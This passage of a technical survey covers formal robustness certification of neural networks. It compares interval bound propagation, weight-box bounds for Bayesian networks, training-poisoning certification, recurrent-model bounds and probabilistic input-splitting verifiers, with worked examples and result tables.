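Wicker and colleagues (2023) tested networks of different sizes on MNIST. For each image, they looked for the largest input change for which they could prove that P_safe was above a threshold, and the smallest for which they could prove that it was below a threshold. Their bounds are inconclusive for changes between these two values. This gap widened as they added layers or neurons. The upper value rose sharply with depth, while the lower one was more stable. They say the gap widens because the verifier has to bound more steps and because having more weights makes the bounds coarser.

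A wide input region can also remove the guarantee. The same study tested a network trained on digits with pictures of clothing. The researchers wanted to prove that no small change to a picture could make the network give any digit a probability above 0.4. They report succeeding for pixel changes of up to 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1, but they could guarantee nothing at 0.10.

The boxes in these tests hold almost none of the posterior because of the ceiling on captured mass, so the exact figures are unreliable. The trend with depth and width still agrees with the theory.

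Certification failed more completely in the same paper's traffic-sign study, which used a network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer to distinguish 50 km/h signs from construction signs. With ordinary training the network was 98% accurate, but Wicker and colleagues could not certify any of the images they tested as either robust or uncertain. They report that training the network with a method that includes worst-case inputs allowed them to certify 53.8% of 250 images against changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value. Accuracy fell to 72%, or 74% according to the paper's section on limitations.

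Because of the ceiling, the 53.8% also cannot be a sound result with the reported settings. The published bounds suggest that the program overstated the probability in the boxes, which would have made images easier to certify. It still certified none after ordinary training, so the output intervals were probably far too wide.

### Weight intervals that grow during training

In some applications the user doesn't choose the width of the weight intervals. In *FullCert*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) consider an attacker who can change every training example by a small amount ε. They keep an interval for each weight throughout training, so that the final intervals form a box containing every network the attacker could have produced. They then pass a test input through this box to check whether the attack could have changed the prediction.

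The intervals can never shrink. Each training step subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weight, and subtracting one interval from another adds their radii:

new radius = old radius + learning rate × radius of the gradient.

Interval arithmetic can greatly overestimate how much an attacker can change a trained weight. Suppose training minimizes ½(θ − a)², where θ is a single weight and the attacker can set a anywhere between −ε and ε. The gradient is θ − a, so with a learning rate of 0.1, each step moves θ a tenth of the way towards a. After 100 steps, θ is very close to a, and its true radius is about ε. Interval arithmetic treats the θ in the gradient as unrelated to the θ being updated, so the computed radius grows by 10% plus 0.1ε at each step and reaches almost 14,000ε after 100 steps.

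Lorenz and colleagues also analyse when training with intervals converges, using a simplified problem with a single optimum. Once a weight's interval contains the optimum, the direction of the next correction is no longer certain, and the intervals start to diverge. They conclude that training should use few steps and that small steps help keep the optimum outside the interval for longer.

The experiments used small networks and Two-Moons, a dataset of points in two interleaved half circles, with ten training runs per setting. Certified accuracy is the share of test points whose predictions were proved correct.

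| Largest change to each value, ε | Certified accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.9% ± 3.6 |
| 0.001 | 82.2% ± 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 71.5% ± 11.2 |
| 0.1 | 36.7% ± 14.8 |

At large ε, some runs failed to converge, depending on the starting weights. At ε = 0.01, certified accuracy rose from 71.5% with 10 neurons per layer to 79.0% with 30, then fell to 63.0% with 40. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the fall to looser bounds. However, runs at this ε typically differed by about 11 percentage points, so the evidence for a peak at 30 neurons is weak.

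The learning rate mattered less than the analysis might suggest. Certified accuracy stayed between 71% and 75% for rates from 0.01 to 10, with the best result at 1. Larger steps widen the intervals, but they probably made up for this by reaching the optimum sooner. Starting close to the optimum also helped. On images of the digits 1 and 7, training from scratch gave a certified accuracy of about 60% at ε = 0.0001, and first training the network on 100 clean examples raised this figure.

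### Bounds that fail at any width

Narrower intervals can fix many of these failures, but not all. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, from November 2026, gives an example of a recurrent model for which the bounds become vacuous no matter how small the initial uncertainty is. The model's memory of the text so far is a set of numbers called the state.

In the example, the state is a pair of numbers. Each update rotates the pair by 45 degrees, shrinks its length by about 15% and adds a small input between −ε/2 and ε/2 to both numbers. Since every update shrinks the state, it never gets further than about 4.7ε from zero. But because of the wrapping effect, the radius of the IBP box after t steps is

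2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1).

After 100 steps this exceeds 200 million ε. Halving ε delays the growth by only about four steps. For a text of unlimited length, no finite box contains its own image after an update, so the guarantee is vacuous for every ε above 0.

The same happened in two trained models whose updates rotate the state in this way, and which classified film reviews with 88% and 84.5% accuracy. The researchers added neutral text before each review and allowed every number in the model's input to change by up to 10⁻⁸. They measured looseness by dividing the safety margin lost under IBP by an estimate of the true loss. Even without added text, boxes gave a looseness of 4.8 × 10⁶⁵. With 1,024 or more added words, the box bounds were too large for the computer's number format on almost every review. Disks, which fit a rotation, kept the looseness between 5,200 and 6,200 at every text length,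 and certified 89% and 93.5% of the reviews in the limit of infinitely long added text.

LSTMs and GRUs, two older kinds of recurrent model, fail differently because their states are bounded, so the box can't grow forever but can still fill much of the available range. The paper constructs an LSTM in which the true effect of a disturbance dies out, yet for every ε above 0 the box grows to a width of at least 0.94, out of a possible 2. In trained models, the true effect of a small change typically shrank with each word, while the interval calculation multiplied it by between 1.2 and 2.3. When a single word varied and was at least 128 words from the end, boxes certified none of the reviews.

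Boxes work much better for models such as Mamba, whose updates multiply each number in the state by a factor between 0 and 1 without mixing the numbers. Looseness in these models hardly changed as the text grew from 256 to 4,096 words. It was still large, from 508 to 178,000, because of the calculations within each step, but it didn't build up over time.

All of these models had fixed weights. If the weights have intervals too, the widths will probably grow in the same way, since uncertain weights add width at every update.

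### Training with interval bounds

One way to avoid vacuous bounds is to train the network so that IBP works well on it. Instead of the usual loss, training minimises an upper bound on the loss that IBP computes over a box of inputs, which penalises wide output intervals. For networks with fixed weights, Mao and colleagues explain why this works and why it reduces accuracy.

In a network with two linear layers, each input affects each output along several paths, one through each hidden neuron. A path's contribution is the product of its two weights. IBP is exact for this network if and only if no two paths between the same input and output have contributions with opposite signs, which means that no contributions cancel in the true calculation.

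Networks with only non-negative weights meet this condition, and so do some others, but it is still very restrictive. A network with d inputs and d outputs has d² combined effects, each of which may be positive or negative. If IBP is exact and no weight is 0, only 2d − 1 of these signs can be chosen freely, or 199 out of 10,000 when d = 100.

Mao and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that training with IBP increases tightness in linear networks, and confirm the effect in ReLU networks. The table gives their results for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10. Tightness is again the exact radius divided by the IBP radius, here for very small input boxes. PGD trains on adversarial examples and uses no interval bounds. IBP-R uses interval bounds as a mild penalty, and SABR passes only a small part of the input box through the network.

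| Training method | Input change | Accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 | not given |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 | not given |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 51.4% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

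After PGD training for input changes of 2/255, the IBP interval is about 1,000 times too wide. Training with IBP makes it only about 1.25 times too wide, but accuracy is 18 percentage points lower than with PGD training. For changes of 8/255, the accuracy gap is 27 points.

High tightness isn't always necessary. For the smaller input change, IBP-R has the highest certified accuracy even though its tightness is only 0.033. This is possible because Mao and colleagues produce the final proofs with a much stronger verifier rather than IBP alone, combining branch and bound with joint relaxations of several neurons. Such a verifier usually takes too much compute for a Bayesian method that checks thousands of weight boxes per input, so a method of that kind probably needs higher tightness and has to accept more of the loss in accuracy.

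When Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP, the share of training images they could certify with IBP peaked at 7 layers. Widening the layers continued to help, but by smaller amounts. These results may not carry over to Bayesian networks, where each extra weight lowers the probability inside a box of a given margin.

Interval training also reduced the looseness of recurrent film-review models such as Mamba from at least 508 to between 1.65 and 2.01. The loss of accuracy varied a great deal. In the first study, models trained with IBP were 62% to 68% accurate, compared with 85.8% to 90.8% for ordinary models. A later study used a gentler training schedule and a penalty that covers texts of unlimited length. One type of model then reached 83.7% accuracy, with guarantees for 72.2% of the reviews however often the added text was repeated. With the same method, Mamba fell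 below 78% accuracy in two of three runs.

IBP is already exact in the linear example, so tighter propagation can't remove the gap. Training can help there only by moving the mean output further from the safety threshold or by reducing the spread of the weights.

### Narrower posteriors

Reducing the spread of the weights greatly raises the lower bound. Suppose the standard deviation of every weight in the linear example becomes 100 times smaller while the mean output and the threshold stay the same. The tolerance rises from 1.28 to 128 output standard deviations, and λ* rises from 0.041 to 4.05. The lower bound from a centred box rises from 10⁻¹⁴⁹⁰ to 0.95, and the true P_safe rises from 0.9 to almost 1.

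The posteriors of the six MNIST networks from 2020 and the two newer ones that Batten and colleagues trained differ by about this factor. Consider a neuron in the first layer that receives 784 pixels, all at full brightness. With λ = 5, the weight intervals give its weighted sum a radius of 0.039 in the 2020 networks and 3.9 in the newer, broader ones. (Real digits are mostly black, so the usual figures are lower.)

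The next table compares three of these networks, each with two hidden layers. The lower bounds come from the corrected sampling method with the best box size. Attack accuracy is the share of images the network still classified correctly when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.05.

| Neurons per layer | Posterior standard deviation | Accuracy | Attack accuracy | Input change in the proof | Average lower bound |
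|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | about 10⁻⁵ | 92% | 16% | 0.001 | 72.0% |
| 150 | about 10⁻³ | 92% | 54% | 0.001 | 49.8% |
| 50 | about 10⁻³ | 96% | 70% | 0.01 | 58.6% |

The networks with 256 and 150 neurons have the same accuracy, and the proofs cover the same input changes. The network with the narrow posterior has the higher proved lower bound, but it is much easier to fool with larger changes, so ranking the two by their bounds would favour the more vulnerable one. Batten and colleagues attribute the greater resistance of the new networks to their broader posteriors. The networks also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the posterior.

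A narrow posterior doesn't guarantee a useful bound either. The largest of the 2020 networks, with two layers of 1,024 neurons, had an average bound of 0%. It was also only 68% accurate and failed on every image under attack, so the network itself may be at least part of the problem.

Narrowing the posterior also reduces the uncertainty the network can represent. With a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵, the example neuron's sum changes by only about 0.0003 from one draw to the next, compared with 0.03 at 10⁻³. A posterior this narrow is justified if the data determine the weights that precisely, but if someone narrows it to make the proof succeed, the bound describes a model with less uncertainty than the data support. Networks drawn from such a narrow posterior are also nearly identical, so a conventional verifier could answer almost the same safety question by checking the network at the posterior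 mean, without weight boxes.

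## Which methods get more from the same computation when weights are uncertain?

A verifier that gives every box the same margin wastes many of its checks, because the largest margin that passes, λ*, varies from image to image. In 2024, Batten and colleagues published two algorithms that find a suitable size for each box. Three other methods change the problem, one by altering the posterior and two by bounding the averaged prediction instead of P_safe.

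### Growing each box until the proof fails

Batten and colleagues call their first algorithm pure iterative expansion. It draws a weight vector from the posterior and tries to prove that the box with margin λ around that vector is safe. If the proof succeeds, the algorithm tries margins of 2λ, 3λ and so on until a proof fails. It keeps the last box that passed and moves on to the next draw.

In the two-weight network from earlier, where outputs up to 1 are safe, suppose λ = 1 and the draw is (−1, −1.2). The first box spans −2 to 0 for w₁ and −2.2 to −0.2 for w₂. This box is safe and holds 0.194 of the probability. Doubling the margin widens the box to −3 to 1 for w₁ and −3.2 to 0.8 for w₂. The highest output in this box is 0.8, so it is also safe, and it holds 0.661 of the probability. Tripling the margin makes the box unsafe, because the corner at (2, 1.8) gives an output of 3.6.

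On the same draws, pure expansion never gives a lower bound below that of fixed boxes. Its first check is the same one the fixed-box method makes. If that check fails, neither method keeps anything from the draw. If it passes, the box that expansion finally keeps contains the fixed box, so it captures at least as much mass. But this comparison assumes equal numbers of draws, not equal computation. In the example above, expansion used three checks on one draw, and the fixed-box method could have tried three draws with the same computation.

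A larger step size λ would need fewer steps than the 8 to 13 that the MNIST networks took, but might stop well short of λ*. For example, suppose a network has 10,000 weights, the box is centred on the mean and λ* is 4.4. Steps of 0.5 would stop at a margin of 4.0, where the box holds 0.53 of the probability, while steps of 0.1 would reach 4.4, where it holds 0.90.

A binary search might save many of these checks. With IBP, any box that contains a failed box also fails, so four checks are enough to find the best of 15 sizes. Pure expansion needs up to 16 checks for the same range.

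Batten and colleagues still centre their boxes on random draws, although growing one more around the posterior mean would add only a few checks.

### Growing further in harmless directions

The second algorithm, gradient-guided iterative expansion, can extend a weight's interval further on one side than the other. It starts from the safety score, the amount by which the output satisfies the safety constraint, and computes the score's gradient with respect to each weight. It extends the upper side of a weight's interval by a factor of 1 + ρ if raising the weight increases the score, and extends the lower side by the same factor if raising the weight lowers the score. It extends both sides if the gradient is 0, as it is for a weight that feeds an inactive ReLU.

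In the two-weight network, with the draw (0.5, 0.5) and λ = 0.5, pure expansion keeps the box where both weights lie between 0 and 1, which holds 0.117 of the probability. The next box reaches 1.5 for both weights and fails. Raising either weight raises the output, so only extending the lower sides is harmless. With ρ = 1, the gradient-guided box runs from −0.5 to 1 for both weights, which is still safe and holds 0.284 of the probability.

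The gradient describes the network only near the sampled weights, and a larger box may contain weights that activate different ReLUs. The verifier still checks every box, so the bounds remain sound, and a misleading gradient can only waste a check or produce a smaller box.

Batten and colleagues also state that this algorithm never does worse than fixed boxes on the same draws. They write out the proof only for pure expansion and call the other case similar, but that case has a gap. The gradient-guided algorithm starts with a larger box than the fixed one, and the larger box may fail verification where the fixed box passes. In the two-weight network with λ = 1, the fixed box around (0.4, −0.3) is safe and holds 0.426 of the probability. Both gradients are 0 at this draw, so with ρ = 0.2 the first gradient-guided box has a margin of 1.2 on every side. This box contains the point (1.6, 0.9),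 where the output of 1.44 is unsafe, so the algorithm keeps nothing. Checking the fixed box first would repair the proof. In practice, a small initial λ makes this kind of loss much less likely.

The earlier example of a sum of 1,000 weights, where only upward errors are harmful, shows how much the longer sides could help in a large network. If λ* is 3, a box centred on the mean holds 0.067 of the probability. Making the lower sides 20% longer raises this to 0.22. Removing the lower limits altogether raises it to 0.26, roughly the square root of 0.067, because each weight can leave its interval on two sides and the algorithm removes the risk on only one of them.

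Weights with a zero gradient can gain on both sides. This may explain the paper's most striking result, in which the lower bound for a single CIFAR-10 image rose from 36.5% without gradient guidance to 97.8% with ρ = 0.2. Removing half of the risk would have raised the bound to only about 60%. Many of the weights therefore probably had no effect on the score near that draw.

### Results for the same number of checks

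For a fair comparison, Batten and colleagues gave all three methods the same limit on LBP calls per image and used the best margin for the fixed boxes. The bounds below are averages over test images, and the last column gives the extra running time needed to compute gradients.

| Network | Input change | Fixed boxes | Pure expansion | Gradient-guided | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 × 128 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% | 3.3% |
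| MNIST, 1 × 256 | 0.025 | 22.0% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 2.5% |
| MNIST, 1 × 512 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% | 1.4% |
| MNIST, 2 × 256 | 0.001 | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% | 0.8% |
| MNIST, 2 × 512 | 0.001 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% | 0.6% |
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| MNIST, 2 × 50, broad posterior | 0.01 | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% | 2.3% |
| MNIST, 2 × 150, broad posterior | 0.001 | 49.8% | 54.9% | 56.4% | 0.4% |
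| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0 | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% | 0.5% |

Adapting the size of the box accounts for most of the improvement in the networks with one hidden layer. For the 1 × 128 network, it more than doubled the average bound, and the gradient added only 1.5 points. The gradient mattered more on CIFAR-10, where it added 8.5 points to the 5.1 from pure expansion. Batten and colleagues explain that the shape of the box matters little when the bound is already close to 0 or 1, and the CIFAR-10 network has more images with bounds in between.

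Some of the smaller differences may depend on a single image. Batten and colleagues used 50 MNIST images when they tested different values of ρ. If the table also uses 50, one image with a near-perfect bound adds 2 points to the average, which is the entire gain for the 2 × 256 network. The gains for the one-layer networks are far too large to come from one image.

The CIFAR-10 guarantee is also weaker than the others. The paper lists an input change of 0, so the input region is just the original photograph. The five convolutional layers have fixed weights, and only the three fully connected layers after them have random weights. The 35.6% is therefore an average lower bound on the probability that a randomly drawn network classifies an unaltered photograph correctly.

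Neither algorithm helped with the 2 × 1,024 network. Growing a box can't produce a useful bound if the proof fails before the box holds an appreciable share of the probability.

Batten and colleagues also estimated P_safe by sampling 50 weight vectors for each network and checking each one with IBP. For most networks, the proved bounds were still below these estimates. The true gap could be larger, because IBP may reject a sampled network that is safe. They suggest using a tighter verifier, since both algorithms work with any method that checks a weight box.

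### Rejecting weights outside a safe box

A lower bound on P_safe may not be enough for a system that runs continuously. If a controller draws new weights at every time step and each draw is safe with probability 0.999, the chance that 1,000 draws are all safe is 0.37. In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) therefore look for a guarantee that holds on every run and for an unlimited time.

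One method starts with a small box around the posterior mean and enlarges it until the proof fails or time runs out. It then changes the deployed network to reject any weight vector outside the box proved safe. The probability of safety under the altered posterior is exactly 1, no matter how little of the original posterior's probability the box holds.

Rejection sampling takes little computation when the weights are independent, because the program can redraw each weight separately until it falls in its interval. With 1,000 weights and a margin of two standard deviations, this takes an average of 1.05 draws per weight. Redrawing all the weights together until they land in the box would give the same distribution, but each complete draw would succeed with a probability of only 6 × 10⁻²¹.

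Restricting the weights to a safe box reduces their uncertainty. Cutting a Gaussian off at two standard deviations from its mean reduces its standard deviation by about 12%, at 1.5 by 26%, and at 0.5 by 72%. A network with a very small safe box therefore behaves almost like one with fixed weights, and its predictions may look more certain than the data justify.

Lechner and colleagues can also test a weight box exactly with a mixed-integer linear program. They remove the weights from the problem to avoid products of unknowns. A hidden value x is never negative after a ReLU, so if a weight lies between μ − ε and μ + ε, its product with x lies between (μ − ε)x and (μ + ε)x, which are both linear in x. In a fully connected network, treating the products separately once x is known keeps the test exact.

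In the earlier example, ReLU(w₁·x) − ReLU(w₂·x), exact testing gives the true range of ±0.22, while IBP gives ±0.40. The program uses on/off variables for the ReLUs, so it also avoids the error that LBP makes at unstable neurons. However, the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, and even with exact testing, a box may fit the safe set poorly.

A controller can cause a crash through a series of acceptable actions, so checking that its outputs are safe at one moment is not enough. Lechner and colleagues look for a set of system states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system can never leave as long as the controller's weights come from the box. They train a second neural network to describe this set. A solver then searches for violations, and the program adds each one to the training data and retrains the network. The proof is complete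 when the solver shows that no violations remain.

The experiments used three simulated systems with two or three state variables. Each system had two controllers, one trained with random weights in every layer and one with fixed weights in the first layer.

| System | Layers with random weights | Largest proved margin | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable linear system | all but the first | 2 | 760 s |
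| Unstable linear system | all | 0.5 | 96 s |
| Inverted pendulum | all but the first | 2 | 40 s |
| Inverted pendulum | all | 1.5 | 877 s |
| Collision avoidance | all but the first | 2 | 154 s |
| Collision avoidance | all | 1.5 | 225 s |

Without retraining on the violations, the method succeeded on only one of the six controllers, with a margin of 0.2. It also failed on both collision-avoidance controllers when training did not start with random states that simulations had labelled safe or unsafe.

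Batten and colleagues say that this approach works only for small networks. On those networks, it gives a much stronger guarantee than a bound on P_safe, if the user is willing to deploy the altered posterior.

### Functional Lagrange multipliers

The other two methods aim for what Wicker and colleagues call decision robustness, a guarantee about the averaged prediction.

*Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) proves such guarantees with a version of Lagrange multipliers. An ordinary Lagrange multiplier is a number that replaces a constraint with a penalty for breaking it. Here each layer's multiplier is a function of the layer's values, and these functions split the problem into smaller ones that a computer can solve separately.

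Consider a random hidden value h that lies between 0 and 1 and has an average of 0.5. Suppose the task is to find an upper bound on the average of h². Looking only at the range of h gives a bound of 1. But for any number θ,

average of h² = average of (h² − θh) + θ · 0.5.

The first term on the right can't exceed the maximum of h² − θh on the interval. With θ = 1 this maximum is 0, so the average of h² is at most 0.5. Every choice of θ gives a valid bound, and a computer can search for the tightest one. Replacing θh with a more flexible function can tighten the bound further. If h is uniformly distributed, using h² as that function gives the exact answer, 1/3, but it requires already knowing the average of h², which the method was meant to find.

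Berrada and colleagues prove that, for whole networks, any set of multiplier functions gives a sound bound and the best possible set gives the exact value. Finding the best functions is as hard as solving the original problem, so the experiments with random weights use linear ones. The last step, which involves the softmax, takes time proportional to 3ᵈ for d labels. For ten labels, this means solving 59,049 small problems, which can run in parallel.

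The method needs a limited range for every layer, which a Gaussian posterior doesn't provide. Berrada and colleagues therefore cut off each weight's distribution at three standard deviations, used LBP to find the range of each layer, and improved the result with multipliers. The table gives the share of 500 MNIST images they certified on networks from the 2020 study by Wicker and colleagues.

| Network | Input change | LBP alone | With multipliers |
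|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 128 | 0.025 | 67.0% | 77.2% |
| 1 × 256 | 0.025 | 66.2% | 76.4% |
| 1 × 512 | 0.025 | 60.2% | 74.6% |
| 2 × 256 | 0.001 | 57.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 × 512 | 0.001 | 79.6% | 87.4% |
| 2 × 1,024 | 0.001 | 39.4% | 42.4% |

LBP took about 17 seconds, and the multipliers added 514 to 523 seconds. That is roughly 30 times as much computation for a gain of 3 to 14 percentage points.

The 2 × 1,024 network had an average bound of 0% in the tests by Batten and colleagues, yet this method certified 42.4% of the images. The first figure is a bound on P_safe, while the second concerns the averaged decision, and they also refer to different posteriors. For the 1 × 512 network, which has about 407,000 weights and biases, the box at three standard deviations holds only about 10⁻⁴⁷⁸ of the original posterior, and the guarantee does not cover the rest.

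*BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023) raises this objection and concludes that the bounds are not sound for the full posterior. That is correct, but the practical difference may be smaller than the tiny probability suggests. Cutting off a Gaussian at three standard deviations reduces its standard deviation by only 1.3%, and about 99.7% of the weights in an ordinary draw already lie within the limits. A user who deploys the truncated posterior, as Lechner and colleagues do, gets the full guarantee and loses very little uncertainty.

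Dropout networks, which switch off neurons at random during prediction, don't need truncation because each layer has a limited range. Berrada and colleagues tested whether such networks would reliably give low confidence to images from unfamiliar categories, even after small changes to the pixels. They measured this by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a familiar image receives higher confidence than an unfamiliar one. For three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, bound propagation alone guaranteed an AUC of at least 0%, and the multipliers raised this guarantee to between 25.6% and 29.5%. Random guessing would score 50%, so even the higher guarantees don't show that the networks detect unfamiliar images better than chance.

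### BNN-DP

Adams and colleagues bound the same averaged prediction without truncating the posterior or using weight boxes. Their method, BNN-DP, works backwards from the output with dynamic programming, which solves a large problem through a sequence of smaller ones. Let V_k(z) be the average final output when layer k has the values z. If the weights of different layers are independent, then

V_{k−1}(z) = average of V_k(ReLU(W·z)),

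where W contains the random weights between the two layers. Repeating this step back to the input gives V₀(x), the average prediction for the input x. The ideal multipliers of Berrada and colleagues follow the same recursion, so both methods approximate the same functions.

BNN-DP gains its advantage by averaging over the weights within each layer. For given values z, a weighted sum with Gaussian weights is itself Gaussian. If it has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its average after the ReLU is

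(μ/2) · [1 + erf(μ/(σ√2))] + (σ/√(2π)) · e^(−μ²/(2σ²)).

The earlier neuron has 256 inputs, all equal to 1. If each weight has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, the weighted sum has a standard deviation of 0.16, and the average after the ReLU is 0.064. A weight box with a margin of three standard deviations allows any value from 0 to 7.68, because it includes the case in which all 256 weights are at their upper limits. BNN-DP gives this case almost no influence on the average.

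The exact functions V_k soon become too complicated to compute, so BNN-DP replaces them with piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds. It divides the possible values of a layer into a main region, which holds most of the probability, and the unbounded region outside it. For the outer region, it relies on Gaussian tails shrinking faster than any linear function grows. Two regions per layer were enough in almost all the experiments. The computation grows polynomially with the number of layers and neurons, but dividing the regions further can take exponential time.

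Adams and colleagues compared BNN-DP with functional multipliers on a regression task, a two-dimensional sine with added noise. The table gives the distance between the upper and lower bounds on the average prediction, so smaller values are better. The input change was 0.01 for networks with one hidden layer, 0.001 for two and 0.0005 for three.

| Network | BNN-DP, full posterior | Multipliers, truncated at 3 standard deviations |
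|---|---|---|
| 1 × 64 | 0.041 | 0.8 |
| 1 × 512 | 0.039 | 2.5 |
| 2 × 64 | 0.109 | 101 |
| 2 × 256 | 0.376 | 92 |
| 3 × 64 | 0.477 | 75 |
| 3 × 256 | 14.18 | 2,882 |

Both methods took about 8 seconds on average. BNN-DP gave far tighter bounds even though it covered the entire posterior. With one hidden layer, its bounds hardly changed as the network became wider. They became looser with depth, though, and a gap of 14.18 is useless for a sine wave that ranges from −1 to 1.

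On MNIST, Adams and colleagues measured the largest input change for which each method could prove the decision stays the same. With one hidden layer of 512 neurons, BNN-DP certified changes of up to 0.0131 on average, compared with 0.0073 for the multipliers. With three layers of 64 neurons, the averages were 0.0032 and 0.0016.

The multipliers certified larger changes than BNN-DP on convolutional networks. On one network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, they reached 0.00122, compared with 0.00065 for BNN-DP. Adams and colleagues attribute this to the shrinking share of the posterior that the multipliers cover as networks grow. But BNN-DP was faster, averaging 3.7 seconds on the Fashion-MNIST networks, compared with 319 seconds for the multipliers.

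### Work since 2024

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that BNN-DP's bounds can still be nearly vacuous. In their MNIST test, they bounded the difference between the highest wrong label's probability and the correct label's, which always lies between −1 and 1. BNN-DP's upper and lower bounds were 1.572 apart, out of a possible 2, and took 25 seconds to compute, while those from their own method, RAC-BNN, were 0.1 apart and took 4.1 seconds.

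But RAC-BNN gives a weaker guarantee. It draws both the weights and the inputs at random, so its bounds are statistical and describe typical input changes, not the worst one. The user chooses the interval width in advance, and the method draws enough samples to achieve it. Its main addition is a bound on the average over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 25%. On Fashion-MNIST, the average difference was negative for all three types of image change that Zhang and colleagues tested, which favours the correct label. Over the worst 25% of outcomes, it was between 0.85 and 0.96, so the network was confidently wrong in many of those cases.

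Other recent methods, including *BaB-prob* (2025) and the 2026 method of Li and colleagues, keep the weights fixed and make the inputs random. The 2024 figures of Batten and colleagues appear to be the latest for sound lower bounds on P_safe from weight boxes.

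## What changes when the inputs are random and the weights are fixed?

An ordinary trained network has a single weight vector, so only the input is left to chance. The task is to bound

P(f(X) ∈ S),

where f is the network and X is a random input with a known distribution. A verifier can again look for boxes it can prove safe and add up their probability, but the boxes now lie in the input space, which usually has far fewer dimensions. The networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for crewless aircraft that often serves as a benchmark, have 5 inputs and about 13,300 weights and biases. With 5 inputs, a verifier can divide the whole space into boxes and keep dividing those it can't settle. This fails for images, which have hundreds of inputs or more, so some methods divide the problem by neuron instead.

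### Input splitting

Input splitting is branch and bound applied to the input space:

1. Start with one box that covers all, or nearly all, of the possible inputs.
2. Bound the safety score over the box with IBP or LBP. The box is safe if the lower bound is at least 0, unsafe if the upper bound is below 0, and undecided otherwise.
3. Split an undecided box in two, bound each half, and repeat.

The verifier can stop at any time, because the following bounds always hold:

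probability in safe boxes ≤ P(f(X) ∈ S) ≤ 1 − probability in unsafe boxes.

The gap between the lower and upper bounds is the total probability of the undecided boxes. The boxes meet only at their edges, so their probabilities can be added without the overlap correction that sampled weight boxes need. A box that fails the check can be split in half, and the halves may pass.

Suppose two inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the output is safe if x₁ + x₂ is at most 1. The true probability of a safe output is 0.5. Cutting each axis into 10 cells gives 100 boxes, of which 45 are safe, 45 are unsafe and 10 cross the diagonal. Boxes that touch the diagonal only at a corner count as decided, because a single point has zero probability. The bounds on the probability are 0.45 and 0.55. Using 100 cells per axis tightens them to 0.495 and 0.505 but requires 10,000 boxes.

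Splitting only the undecided boxes takes far fewer checks than using a uniform grid. If the verifier cuts each undecided square into four, it reduces the gap to 1/128 after 509 checks, whereas a uniform grid with the same gap has 16,384 boxes.

The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Ten cells per axis give 10⁵ boxes for 5 inputs and 10⁷⁸⁴ for an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels. The bounds also get looser for the same number of cells per axis. If five uniform inputs are safe when their sum is at most 2.5, the 100,000 boxes leave 24% of the probability undecided, so the bounds are 0.38 and 0.62. Reducing the gap to 0.1 took 100 boxes with two inputs, but takes a grid of about 8 million with five.

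The number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of inputs when only undecided boxes are split. The undecided boxes lie along the safety boundary, which has one dimension fewer than the input space, so with d inputs and k cells per axis their number grows roughly as kᵈ⁻¹ instead of kᵈ. This reduction helps a lot with 5 inputs but is useless with 784, unless most of the inputs hardly affect the output.

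### The verifier of Boetius, Leue and Sutter

Boetius and colleagues built a verifier called PV on this scheme. In each round, it takes a batch of the undecided boxes with the highest probability and bounds them in parallel with CROWN. To choose a split, it tries splitting each input, bounds the two halves with the faster IBP, and picks the split with the best IBP bound.

Always splitting the longest side makes the bounds converge to the true probability, provided that the score has zero probability of being exactly 0. The IBP rule lacks this guarantee but was the fastest in practice. Alternating between the two rules restores the guarantee at a similar speed.

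The next table shows how the bounds tighten with time for three ACAS Xu networks. Each figure is the share of uniformly distributed inputs that violate one safety property. The exact values come from a counting program by Marzari and colleagues, which ran on more powerful hardware.

| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact value | Time for exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
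| N₄,₃ | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| N₄,₉ | 0.00–3.31% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| N₅,₈ | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

An hour is 360 times as long as ten seconds. With five inputs and a flat safety boundary, checking 360 times as many boxes should shrink the gap by a factor of about 4.4, the fourth root of 360. The actual gaps shrank by factors of 4.4, 16 and 5.4, so the estimate is roughly right for two of the three networks and too low for the other.

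PV can also check statements that combine several probabilities. One test of fairness in hiring requires the chance of a "yes" for a disadvantaged group to be at least 80% of the chance for an advantaged group. If PV bounds these chances at 0.42 to 0.44 and 0.48 to 0.50 respectively, the ratio is at least 0.42/0.50 = 0.84, which is above the required 0.80 and proves the claim. In a benchmark based on US census data, PV took under 30 minutes to decide such statements for up to seven inputs, but over an hour for eight.

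### Splitting along the safety boundary

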